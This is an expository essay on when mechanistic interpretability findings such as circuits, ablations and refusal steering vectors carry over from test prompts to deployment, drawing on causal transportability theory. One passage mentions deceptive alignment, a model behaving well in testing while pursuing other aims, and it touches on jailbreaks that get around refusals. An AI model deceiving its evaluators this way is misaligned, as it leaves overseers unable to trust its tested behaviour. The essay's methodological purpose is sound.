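# When mechanistic findings about a model hold in deployment

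## Background: causal claims about networks and the problem of external validity

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its outputs. Researchers change something inside a network, record what happens to the output, and report a causal account of the behaviour, called a mechanistic finding. They might report, for example, that certain components copy a name or that a direction in the network's activations produces refusals. The finding is based on a set of test inputs (the test distribution, P), but the people who rely on it mostly care about the inputs the model will meet in real use (the deployment distribution, P*). Medicine and the social sciences have long faced the same problem with experiments on people, where it is called the problem of external validity. Transportability is the formal theory of when a causal result from one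 population can be used to infer the result for another.

### Activations and what researchers do to them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training sets the weights, the fixed numbers that determine those steps. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from input to input. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for each possible next token.

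The usual operations are easiest to see in a network small enough to work by hand. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give one that returns the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three neurons and an output Z:

- Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- Y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃)

ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For the pair (3, 5), the three activations are 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5. For (5, 3), they are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is again 5.

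Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation with a neutral value. Setting Y₂ to 0 lowers the output for (3, 5) from 5 to 4 but doesn't change the output for (5, 3), where Y₂ is already 0. Besides zero, the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists the mean, a random value and a value resampled from another input as options. The mean of Y₂ over these two pairs is 1, and setting Y₂ to 1 changes the outputs to 4.5 and 5.5. Because the mean depends on the test inputs, a different test set can give a different ablation.

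Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Copying Y₂ = 2 from the (3, 5) run into the (5, 3) run raises the output to 6, which is larger than either number. No pair of inputs makes Y₁ and Y₂ both positive, so the patched network is in a state it never reaches on its own. A patch can therefore reveal an effect that a part is able to have on the output but doesn't have on any real input.

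A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from the activations. For example, a probe on Y₂ can detect whether the second number is larger. A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. If a fourth neuron held a copy of x₁ but had no connection to Z, a probe could read x₁ from it perfectly, yet ablating the neuron would change nothing. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to trained models that similarly encode linguistic properties their training task does not need.

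A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to the activations during a run to push the output in a chosen direction. Unlike ablating Y₂, adding 2 to Y₃ raises Z by 1 for every pair. Researchers have used steering vectors to make language models refuse requests, an example that Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) return to several times in *Position*.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. On pairs where the second number is larger, Y₂ and Y₃ form a complete circuit, because Y₁ is always 0. A much-studied example from a real model is the circuit that Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. It handles indirect object identification, for example, finishing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

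Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few "features" drawn from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as legal language. However, the same data can yield different sets of features. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe experiments by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data.

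### A network as a structural causal model

The language for causal claims comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others. A structural causal model, in the definition that Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use, consists of:

- background variables U, which stand for everything that enters from outside;
- variables V inside the model;
- one function for each variable in V, which fixes its value from other variables and from U;
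- a probability distribution over U.

The do-operation, written do(x), replaces the function for a variable X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the distribution of an outcome Y in the altered model. It can differ from the distribution of Y among cases where X happened to equal x. For example, if older people seek a drug more often than younger people, outcomes among those who choose to take it are not a reliable guide to what would happen if everyone took it.

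A network with fixed weights fits this definition exactly. U is the input, plus any random numbers used to sample the output. The variables are the activations and the output, the functions are the network's arithmetic, and the distribution over U is the mix of inputs. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes the same structure as a graph in which each component is a node between input and output. Ablation and patching are do-operations on an activation h, written do(h). Steering adds a constant to the function for h, which Geiger and colleagues would class as a "soft" intervention.

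In medicine the functions are unknown, and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. In a network every function is known, and a researcher can run the same input twice. Write e(u) for the effect of an intervention on input u, the output with the intervention minus the output without it. For do(Y₂ = 0) in the small network,

e(x₁, x₂) = −½ max(x₂ − x₁, 0).

An experiment usually reports the average of e(u) over P, but predicting what happens in deployment requires the average over P*. If the weights and the rest of the set-up stay the same, e is the same function in both cases and only the mix of inputs changes.

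Nobody can evaluate e(u) for all the inputs that matter, and a list of such values is not what people want from interpretability. Geiger and colleagues observe that all the low-level causal facts about a network are already known, as weights and activation functions, but that they give no understanding. Researchers therefore summarise the network in a high-level model, a short causal description with few variables. The summary omits details that may matter more on some inputs than on others.

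### Internal and external validity

In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell and the statistician Julian Stanley distinguished between the internal and external validity of an experiment. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in that particular experiment. External validity concerns a question they posed in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*: "To what populations, settings, treatment variables, and measurement variables can this effect be generalized?" Each item has a counterpart in work on networks. The population is the set of inputs, the setting includes the standing instructions a chatbot receives, the treatment variable is the kind of ablation or patch, and the measurement variable is the score the researcher computes from the output.

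Campbell and Stanley listed eight threats to internal validity and four to external validity. One of the four is an interaction between selection and treatment, meaning that the treatment may have its effect only on the kind of subjects selected. An interpretability researcher who writes every test prompt from a single sentence template runs the same risk, since the finding may hold only for prompts of that form. Campbell and Stanley also held that the question of external validity can never be completely answered.

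Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the problem with a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose result somebody wants to apply in New York. Even if the trial is faultless, its average effect may be wrong for New York, because New Yorkers in the example are older and age may change how people respond. Pearl and Bareinboim go beyond listing such threats and ask what would have to be true for the result to carry over. One sufficient assumption is that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. Researchers could then calculate the average effect in New York without a second trial, by weighting the effect measured for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population.

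Pearl and Bareinboim call such statements "licensing assumptions" and complain that the literature on external validity had offered few of them. They argue that listing threats makes an author look prudent, whereas stating an assumption invites attack, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." Stating assumptions in general form also requires a notation for where two populations may differ. Pearl and Bareinboim provide one with selection diagrams, which are causal diagrams with extra nodes for the suspected differences. They use these diagrams to show that some results carry over after adjustment and that others cannot be carried over from the available data.

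Interpretability researchers seem to have the same habit. Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers on circuits, autoencoders, probes and related methods. None had a section stating the assumptions needed to get from its evidence to its causal claim, though six discussed some of them in part. An extension to thirty papers had similar results, but it is weaker evidence because its two coders worked from titles and abstracts, which would rarely mention such a section. This criticism is mostly about internal validity, which is whether the experiment supports the causal claim even on the test inputs. Joshi and colleagues extend it to external validity and ask researchers to state the conditions under which their conclusions will transfer.

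### Why the mechanism has to cover untested inputs

A developer who tests a model's behaviour without studying its mechanisms can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of twenty tokens, and real prompts can run to thousands. Sampling helps with common inputs but gives developers little information about rare ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing something else.

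Knowledge of a network's mechanisms is supposed to make it possible to predict its behaviour on new inputs. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network partly as the ability to use this knowledge to predict behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. They trace the hope to a basic hypothesis of deep learning, that models generalize by sharing computation across cases. If a model handles new inputs by reusing the computation it applied to old ones, a correct account of that computation should apply to the new inputs too.

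But researchers also use test inputs to find mechanisms. A claim about a circuit based on a few hundred prompts generalizes from a sample, just as a behavioural test score does, and it predicts behaviour on other prompts only if the same circuit is at work there. Algebra shows that the three-neuron network uses the same mechanism for every pair of positive numbers, but for large language models researchers usually have only averages over test prompts.

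A model can also use different computations within what looks like one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits on differently worded variants of the same task, using 600 prompts for each search. For some pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant. There were no such pairs for arithmetic, so rewording a task does not always change the mechanism.

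### Behaviour, intervention and explanation

The question of whether a finding will hold in deployment combines three questions that can have different answers: whether the behaviour will persist, whether the intervention will still work, and whether the explanation will still be true.

Suppose a researcher has studied the three-neuron network only on pairs such as (3, 5) and (10, 12), where both numbers are positive and the second is larger by two. The network returns the larger number, and setting Y₂ to 0 lowers the output by exactly 1. The researcher concludes that Y₃ holds the sum, Y₂ holds the second number minus the first, and the output is half of Y₂ + Y₃. This explanation is correct for the test pairs. The results below show how well the explanation holds for three new pairs.

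| New pair | Is the output the larger number? | Effect of setting Y₂ to 0 | Is the explanation true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | Yes, 9 | −4 | Yes |
| (5, 3) | Yes, 5 | 0 | No: Y₁ now does the work of Y₂ |
| (−5, −3) | No, 1 instead of −3 | −1 | No: Y₃ holds 0 instead of the sum, −8 |

With (1, 9), the explanation still holds, but the size of the effect changes. With (5, 3), the intervention no longer works, but a behavioural test would not detect a problem. With (−5, −3), the intervention has exactly the same effect as before, but the network now gives the wrong answer.

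In trained models too, an intervention or a circuit can work when the explanation for it is wrong or unproven. In a case that Lin and Liu describe, Makelov and colleagues patched what looked like the right direction in a model's activations and got the change they expected. Patching a different direction, at right angles to the first, produced the same change, so the success of the first patch did not establish the explanation. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes prompt variants on which the algorithm attributed to the indirect-object circuit would fail completely. The circuit did far better than the full model on these variants while reusing many of the same components, so the published account of what those components compute did not hold there.

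Self-repair also complicates ablations. After a researcher removes a component, later ones can partly compensate, and Hu and colleagues note that the amount of compensation varies across inputs. An ablation that disables a behaviour on the test prompts may therefore leave more of it intact on other prompts.

The most direct evidence of how much the answers to these questions can differ comes from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training strings equally well. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings where the rules give different answers, some models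 counted brackets and others checked the nesting. A few single-layer models used only the first symbol, probably because of a leftover circuit that had no detectable effect on familiar strings.

Li and colleagues then looked at attention patterns, the activations that determine how much a model draws on each position in the string. Patterns recorded only on familiar strings predicted fairly well which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar ones. But ablation showed that some of the attention heads whose patterns predicted the nesting rule suppressed it, so the patterns predicted behaviour even though the obvious causal explanation was false. The effect of ablating a head on familiar strings also correlated only weakly with the effect on unfamiliar ones. The models were tiny, with at most three layers, and the task was built to have two competing rules, so attention patterns may not be as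 informative in a large language model.

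## Stating the finding and the deployment it is meant to cover

"This direction controls refusal" is a typical mechanistic finding, but it doesn't yet predict anything about deployment. A prediction needs a quantity, and the finding doesn't specify what the researcher does to the direction, what counts as a refusal, or which prompts the result covers.

### From a sentence to a quantity

Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study aims to measure its estimand. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the usual interpretability scores as estimands of a single form. The researcher draws an input x from a stated distribution of inputs and an intervention i from a stated distribution of interventions, Π. The estimand is the average of a score Y over both:

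θ(P, Π) = E[Y(x, i)], with x drawn from P and i drawn from Π.

For a single steering vector, Π always returns the same intervention. Let v be the direction, α the strength with which the researcher adds it, and R(x) a score of 1 if the model refuses prompt x and 0 if it complies. One reading of "controls refusal" is then

θ(P) = E[R(x) with αv added − R(x) without it], with x drawn from P,

which is the rise in the refusal rate. Another researcher might remove the direction from the activations on harmful prompts and measure how far refusals fall. The word "controls" fits both experiments, but neither result implies the other. Adding v could make a model refuse harmless requests even if it normally refuses harmful ones by some other route.

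The choice of output measure matters just as much. Suppose a vector raises the probability of a refusal on two prompts as follows.

| | Probability of refusal | Effect on the most likely reply | Effect on the probability | Effect on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.10 → 0.40 | 0 (still complies) | +0.30 | +1.79 |
| Prompt B | 0.45 → 0.55 | 1 (now refuses) | +0.10 | +0.40 |

If the tests contain four prompts like A for every one like B, and deployment has the opposite mix, the average effect on the most likely reply rises from 0.2 in the tests to 0.8 in deployment, while the average effect on the probability falls from 0.26 to 0.14. Whether the vector works better in deployment therefore depends on which effect is measured.

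*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) studied models' explanations of their own answers. Its primary measure, chosen in advance, was applied to 48 tokens of text generated greedily, always taking the most likely next token. An intervention that never changes which token is most likely leaves this text unchanged and scores exactly zero. Almost every result on the primary measure was zero, so the study's conclusions all rest on a different measure.

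Circuit researchers often report a ratio called faithfulness. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure the fraction of the gap between the fully ablated model and the intact one that the circuit recovers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) divides the average recovery by the average gap, whereas Asiaee's recovery score for patching averages the ratios for individual inputs. If a circuit recovers 9 out of 10 units on one prompt and 0.1 out of 1 on another, the first method gives 0.83 and the second gives 0.5. Asiaee also clips each ratio to between 0 and 1, so a patch that makes the behaviour worse scores the same as one that does nothing.

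### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl's causal ladder sorts questions into three rungs by the evidence they need, and Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate it.

On the lowest rung, association, a researcher records which prompts the model refuses and finds that a layer's activations h predict refusal y, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). This is enough to show that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there.

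On the middle rung, the researcher sets h to a chosen value and compares p(y | do(h)) with p(y). If they differ, intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

A question on the top rung is about a particular case, such as which change to h would have made the model refuse a prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. The answer supports a claim about only that run.

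Counterfactual claims about raw activations seem easier to verify than Joshi and colleagues suggest. They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable because such claims require a structural model that specifies what stays fixed when h changes, which they say ordinary activation patching lacks. But a network with fixed weights is itself a structural causal model. A researcher can rerun the jailbroken prompt with a different h, reusing the random numbers that selected the tokens, and see what happens. Claims about concepts are harder to verify. To learn whether the model would have refused had it represented the request as harmful, the researcher must know which change in the activations amounts to representing harm, and that is usually the point in dispute.

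Predictions about deployment mostly concern the middle rung of the ladder, the average effect of an intervention, taken over P* instead of P. Moving from P to P* changes the inputs but keeps the claim on the same rung, so a claim can be of the right kind for its evidence and still cover too many inputs.

### An audit of claims and methods

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot audit of 186 claims in 50 papers from 2021 to 2026 to see how often the wording of papers suggests a higher rung than their methods reach. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the claims and, under human oversight, assigned each a rung for its method and a rung for its wording. Probing counted as association, and patching and ablation counted as intervention. Words such as "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" counted as counterfactual.

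Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%) were worded at a higher rung than the method's. Of these, 76 were one rung too high and 23 were two. The rate was nearly the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so the need to compress an abstract doesn't explain the mismatch. Circuit-discovery papers had a mean rate of 64%, compared with 35% for applied work.

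These figures depend a good deal on the annotator. When seven language models rated the same claims again from a fixed prompt, the share they marked as too strong ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5, one of the seven, marked only 41.9% this time. Agreement on which rung each claim's wording belonged on was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 threshold set by Joshi and colleagues. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 16% needed corrections, mostly to where in the paper the claim appeared.

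The audit is also inconsistent about the word "encodes". Under its rules, a claim that uses the word to report a probing result is two rungs above its evidence. But the checklist for researchers in the same appendix classes "X encodes Y" as an association, which a probe can establish. Joshi and colleagues report that the overall rate falls to 47.0% if 12 claims that rest only on conventional phrasing no longer count. They also warn against using the audit as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable. The audit shows that readers can easily take many claims as stronger than the evidence, but the exact proportion is uncertain.

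The rungs don't measure whether a finding is claimed for more inputs than it was tested on. Joshi and colleagues noticed findings from a single distribution stated as if they were general, and such a claim can still have a gap of zero.

### Ablations that contain the test data

Mean ablation replaces an activation h with its mean over a dataset D, written do(h = E_D[h]). Researchers usually take D from the test prompts or similar ones, so the intervention itself depends on the test distribution.

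The three-neuron network from the previous section, where Y₂ contributes ½Y₂ to the output, shows the consequences. Suppose the test pairs are (3, 5) and (10, 12), and Y₂ is 2 for both. Suppose also that half the deployment inputs are (1, 9), where Y₂ is 8, and half are (5, 3), where Y₂ is 0.

| Value given to Y₂ | Effect on each test pair | Effect on (1, 9) | Effect on (5, 3) | Average effect in deployment |
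|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| 2, the test mean | 0 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| 4, the deployment mean | +1 | −2 | +2 | 0 |

A researcher who "mean-ablates Y₂" in the tests and again in deployment, recomputing the mean each time, finds an average effect of zero both times. This agreement is an artefact of recomputing the mean, because the output here is linear in Y₂ and replacing Y₂ with its own mean leaves the average output unchanged. With the mean from the tests, the average effect in deployment is −1.

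An ablation can depend on the layout of the test prompts. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses mean activations computed separately for each token position over a large set of arithmetic problems, and aligns these positions with those in the prompts being ablated. A free-form request with the numbers in different places has no obvious counterpart to position five, for example, so the same ablation may not be defined for it.

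Patching similarly depends on the donor input that supplies the new activation. In interchange interventions, which swap internal values between two inputs, Asiaee treats both the donor distribution and the probability of swapping each variable as part of the claim. A swap probability of 0.1 tests the explanation under mild disturbance, while 0.5 is a much more severe test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) discusses a stricter standard than mean ablation, under which any value an irrelevant component took during pretraining should be an acceptable substitute. In early results the researchers found this standard much harder to satisfy, though they argue that mean ablation loses relatively little. An explanation that passed the stricter test would depend less on the choice of test prompts.

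Zero ablation does not use the test data, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Another option in the paper is to use the constant that minimises the model's loss. That constant depends on data, since the loss is an average over some set of inputs.

The choice of replacement value matters more in some analyses than in others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads, attention heads that take over when others are disabled, in GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's own method, which ranks heads conditionally on other ablations, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 under four kinds of replacement.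 *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that faithfulness scores for circuits can change substantially with the ablation method. The prompts in the backup-head experiment all came from the same task, so it shows sensitivity to the replacement value alone, without any change in the inputs.

Epidemiologists call this problem multiple versions of treatment. Hernán and VanderWeele (2011), in *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference*, consider treatments such as "prevention of obesity", which can be carried out in many ways. If version k has effect τₖ and makes up a share πₖ of the treatment in a population, the overall effect is Σ πₖτₖ. This effect can change between populations even if every τₖ stays the same, and nobody can predict it without knowing the versions. For example, *Metabolic syndrome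 and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD* defines its exposure as having at least three of five metabolic abnormalities, which 16 different combinations satisfy, and warns that its estimate will not carry over unchanged to a population with a different mix of combinations.

Interpretability researchers are better placed than epidemiologists here, because they can write down the exact version of the intervention they used. They can either freeze its numbers or state a rule for recomputing them. Freezing suits an intervention that a developer will ship, such as a steering vector, since the deployed model will receive the same numbers. A rule makes more sense when an ablation tests whether a component matters on some set of inputs, because a mean computed on earlier inputs may be far from any of the component's activations on the new ones. But the same rule produces different interventions in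 different distributions, and a comparison of the results should account for that.

### Describing the target

Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, give Campbell and Stanley's four questions about generalization a formal statement. They write the effect that a researcher wants to know as

E over P* of [Y*(T* = 1, c*) − Y*(T* = 0, c*)].

Each asterisk marks something that may differ from the experiment: the units, the treatment T, the outcome Y or the context c. Each difference is harmless under its own condition. The table shows what these differences mean for the refusal vector.

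| Dimension | What the researcher specifies for a language model | When a difference does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The prompts, including any earlier turns of the conversation | Prompts alike in the recorded features respond alike, whether or not the tests would have included them |
| Treatments | The layer, vector, strength and token positions, or the exact ablation | The tested and deployed interventions have the same average effect |
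| Outcomes | The score and how the model generates its reply | The effect on the test score equals the effect on the outcome that matters |
| Contexts | The standing instructions (system prompt), tools and interface, and any cues that reveal a test | The context changes the effect only through features that the researcher has measured |

The outcome condition is easy to overlook. Egami and Hartman discuss an experiment in Zimbabwe on whether fear discourages political dissent. For ethical and practical reasons, the researcher couldn't measure attendance at opposition meetings, so she recorded answers to hypothetical questions and whether people would wear a wristband with a pro-democracy slogan. Similarly, the probability that a reply begins with "I can't" is only a proxy for refusal, because a model can begin with those words and still provide the instructions.

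Whether a variable belongs to the units or the context depends on the experiment. Egami and Hartman give the example of a campaign to raise turnout. If the experiment took place only in an electorally safe district, competitiveness is part of the context, because the data contain no competitive districts. If it covered both kinds of district, competitiveness is a property of the units. By the same reasoning, a system prompt that never varied in the tests is part of the context, and a researcher can't use the data to estimate how the effect depends on it. If the tests used many system prompts, the researcher can measure that dependence and reweight the results to match the mix of prompts in deployment.

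Researchers also have to decide whether they are predicting the size of an effect or only its sign. Egami and Hartman show that predicting the sign requires weaker assumptions. The sign may be enough for a theory about what a direction does, but a developer who relies on the vector to block dangerous requests needs to know the size of the effect.

### Whether the deployment distribution can be specified

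All of this assumes that a P* exists. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, deny that open-ended chat has an empirically warranted one. Defining a probability distribution over all possible inputs gives no reason to think that future conversations will follow it. What a user types next depends on the user's choices, the interface, the surrounding workflow and the model's previous replies, and past conversations alone can't identify that process. They argue that a benchmark average can't serve as a guarantee without a justified link between tests and future use.

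The objection is especially hard to answer for interventions, because an intervention can change the inputs. Suppose a steered model refuses 90% of harmful requests in a test. In deployment, every refused user rephrases once, and the model refuses half of the rephrased requests. For every 100 users, the model refuses 135 of 190 requests, or 71%, and 55 users eventually get an answer. The steering vector's effect on each individual request may still be what the test results led us to expect. But users rephrased because the steered model refused them, so logs from before the vector's release would contain fewer rephrased requests.

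One option is to take a random sample of logged conversations. This requires no theory of how users behave, and each logged prompt already includes the model's earlier replies. But logs only cover past usage, under the old model and interface, and they contain little information about rare inputs. If a random sample of 10,000 conversations contains no example of some attack, the attack's true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, or 300 conversations a day for a service that handles a million a day.

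Developers can also limit the claim to a named use. Mukundan and colleagues accept that developers may be able to define a defensible distribution for a bounded workflow, and they want regulators to require explicit limits on tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions. A claim about a tool that summarises insurance letters is much easier to defend than one about a general assistant built on the same model, but the narrower claim no longer applies when people use the tool for something else.

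When even a named use is too varied to treat as one distribution, a researcher can make the claim for a set of distributions. Mukundan and colleagues accept that analysis over plausible environments can support narrower claims. Suppose the refusal rate with the vector is 95% for direct requests, 90% for role-play and 60% for requests in code. Any mix of the three then has a refusal rate of at least 60%. If requests in code never exceed a fifth of the total, the rate is at least 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. A researcher can calculate both bounds without knowing the actual mix, but they are valid only if the rates within each type hold in deployment, and they don't cover any type of request the tests left out.

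The objection therefore defeats a guarantee that a finding will hold for every input a chatbot receives, but not a claim that is limited to specified inputs and can lapse when they change. Developers who want to rely on a mechanistic finding can usually make the more limited claim.

### A fully specified claim

An operator who plans to add a refusal vector to a homework chatbot might state the following (the chatbot and the numbers are invented):

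> In version 3.1 of the model, with the chatbot's standard system prompt and usual sampling settings, adding the stored vector 6v to the activations after layer 14 at every token raises the refusal rate by at least 30 percentage points. This increase is an average over English-language requests for help making weapons, each with the preceding conversation, in the same mix as in a random sample of the chatbot's November 2026 logs. A refusal is a complete reply that two human raters agree withholds the instructions.

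Suppose that tests on 3,000 prompts drawn independently from P gave an average rise of 40 points. The score for each prompt lies between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality, which Asiaee applies to averages of this kind, gives a margin of

2 × √(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 3,000)) ≈ 0.05

at 95% confidence. The average over P is therefore at least 35 points. No number of extra test prompts from P would extend this result to P*. For that, the operator has to assume that requests alike in the features recorded in the tests respond alike in the chatbot, and that the mix of those features doesn't differ enough to cost more than five points.

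Lin and Liu propose that researchers list such assumptions, test at least one, and state how the conclusion changes if one fails. Here the operator can test both by running the model with and without the vector on a few hundred of the logged requests. If users respond to the new refusals by rephrasing, the claim about November's requests may still be true, but the operator will need a new sample of logs before applying it to later requests.

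## Marking what differs between test and deployment

The operator of the homework chatbot had to assume that the refusal vector has a similar effect on requests that are alike in certain recorded features. Whether this is reasonable depends on why the deployed requests differ from the test requests, and comparing statistics for the two sets often can't show why they differ. Pearl and Bareinboim's selection diagrams make the suspected reasons explicit.

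### From Los Angeles to New York

Pearl and Bareinboim give three versions of their example about Los Angeles and New York. In each, researchers in Los Angeles randomize a treatment t and measure an outcome y and a third variable z, whose distribution differs between the cities. In New York they can only observe people who choose their own treatment. P denotes probabilities in Los Angeles and P* those in New York, and the numbers below are invented.

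Suppose z is age, and the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among younger people and by 30 among older people. Half the people in Los Angeles are older, so the average effect there is 20 points. If three quarters of New Yorkers are older and people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the average effect in New York is ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 30 = 25 points. The general formula is

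P*(y | do(t)) = Σ_z P(y | do(t), z) P*(z).

Demographers have reweighted figures in this way for more than a century. Pearl and Bareinboim add a test of when the method is valid. The method can fail even when the data look exactly the same.

Suppose instead that z is language skill. Skill doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome, but it is correlated with age, which nobody measured. In the Los Angeles trial, the effect is 26 points among highly skilled people, most of whom are older, and 14 points among the rest. More people are highly skilled in New York, and this could have happened in at least two ways.

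| | Younger people who are highly skilled | Older people who are highly skilled | Share of people who are older | Share who are highly skilled | True average effect | Estimate after reweighting by skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| New York, if young people there learn sooner | 50% | 80% | 50% | 65% | 20 | 21.8 |
| New York, if its people are older | 20% | 80% | 75% | 65% | 25 | 21.8 |

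If young New Yorkers learn sooner, the cities have the same mix of ages, and the right formula makes no adjustment:

P*(y | do(t)) = P(y | do(t)).

If New Yorkers are older, that formula is wrong, and no calculation from skill alone gives the correct 25 points. Reweighting by skill gives 21.8 points, which is wrong under both explanations.

The method fails because people's response depends on their age and not on their skill. Among people at skill level z, the outcome in New York is

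P*(y | do(t), z) = Σ_age P(y | do(t), age) P*(age | z).

The effect among highly skilled people is 26 points in Los Angeles. In New York it is 22.3 points if young people learn sooner and 28.5 if the population is older, because the mix of ages among highly skilled people differs between the two cities.

In the last version, z is a biomarker that the treatment changes and that in turn influences the outcome, as cholesterol may do for heart disease. Suppose that 80% of treated people stay healthy if their marker falls and 30% if it doesn't. The marker falls in 60% of treated people in Los Angeles, so 60% of them stay healthy. In New York it falls in only 40% of the people who take the drug, so the prediction is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. The formula is

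P*(y | do(t)) = Σ_z P(y | do(t), z) P*(z | t).

The weights must come from New Yorkers who took the drug. If only 20% of all New Yorkers have a low marker, weighting by that share would give 40%, which is wrong because the share includes people who never took the drug.

### Selection diagrams

A selection diagram starts from a causal diagram that both populations share, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. The researcher then adds a selection node, S, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. Formally, a mechanism differs if the variable's function or the distribution of its background variables differs.

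Each missing arrow from S represents an assumption. If S doesn't point at y, the researcher is assuming that the same mechanism produces the outcome in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that deciding which arrows to leave out takes more knowledge than drawing a causal diagram for one population. A researcher who wants to avoid all assumptions can point S at every variable, but then the results of the Los Angeles trial can't be applied to New York.

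| z | S points at | Other arrows | Formula for P*(y \| do(t)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | z | z → t, z → y, t → y | Σ_z P(y \| do(t), z) P*(z) |
| Skill, if young people learn sooner | z | age → z, age → t, age → y, t → y | P(y \| do(t)) |
| Skill, if the population is older | age | age → z, age → t, age → y, t → y | None, if nobody measured age |
| Biomarker | z | t → z, z → y, t → y | Σ_z P(y \| do(t), z) P*(z \| t) |

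Hidden factors may also influence both the treatment and the outcome in all four rows.

The researcher looks in the diagram for paths that connect S to y, following arrows in either direction. In a chain such as S → age → y, conditioning on the middle variable blocks the path. Where two arrows meet, as in S → skill ← age, the path is blocked unless the researcher conditions on the middle variable. Pearl and Bareinboim compare the effect of conditioning in this second case to tossing two coins. The results are independent, but once we know that at least one coin came up tails, learning that the first was heads tells us that the second was tails.

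A set of variables is S-admissible if conditioning on it, together with the treatment, blocks every path between S and y. The researcher checks this after deleting all arrows into t, because an intervention overrides whatever normally determines the treatment. If z is S-admissible, then

P*(y | do(t), z) = P(y | do(t), z).

Age is S-admissible in the first row because it blocks S → age → y. In the second row, the collider at skill already blocks the only path, S → skill ← age → y, so the empty set is S-admissible and the researcher should adjust for nothing. Conditioning on skill would open that path, which is why reweighting turned a correct answer of 20 into 21.8. In the third row, S → age → y doesn't pass through skill, so conditioning on skill can't block it.

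An effect is transportable if the diagram, the experiments and observations from the source, and the observations from the target together determine its value in the target. More precisely, every pair of models that fits the diagram and these data must give the same value for the effect in the target. The effect is directly transportable if it is the same in both populations, as in the second row. People usually mean direct transport when they say that a finding "generalizes", but an effect can differ greatly between the populations and still be transportable.

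### When a formula exists

Some diagrams need longer calculations than these. The general method uses the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain do. Each rule applies only if certain paths in the diagram are blocked:

- Rule 1 adds or removes an observation.
- Rule 2 exchanges an intervention, do(t), for an observation of t.
- Rule 3 adds or removes an intervention.

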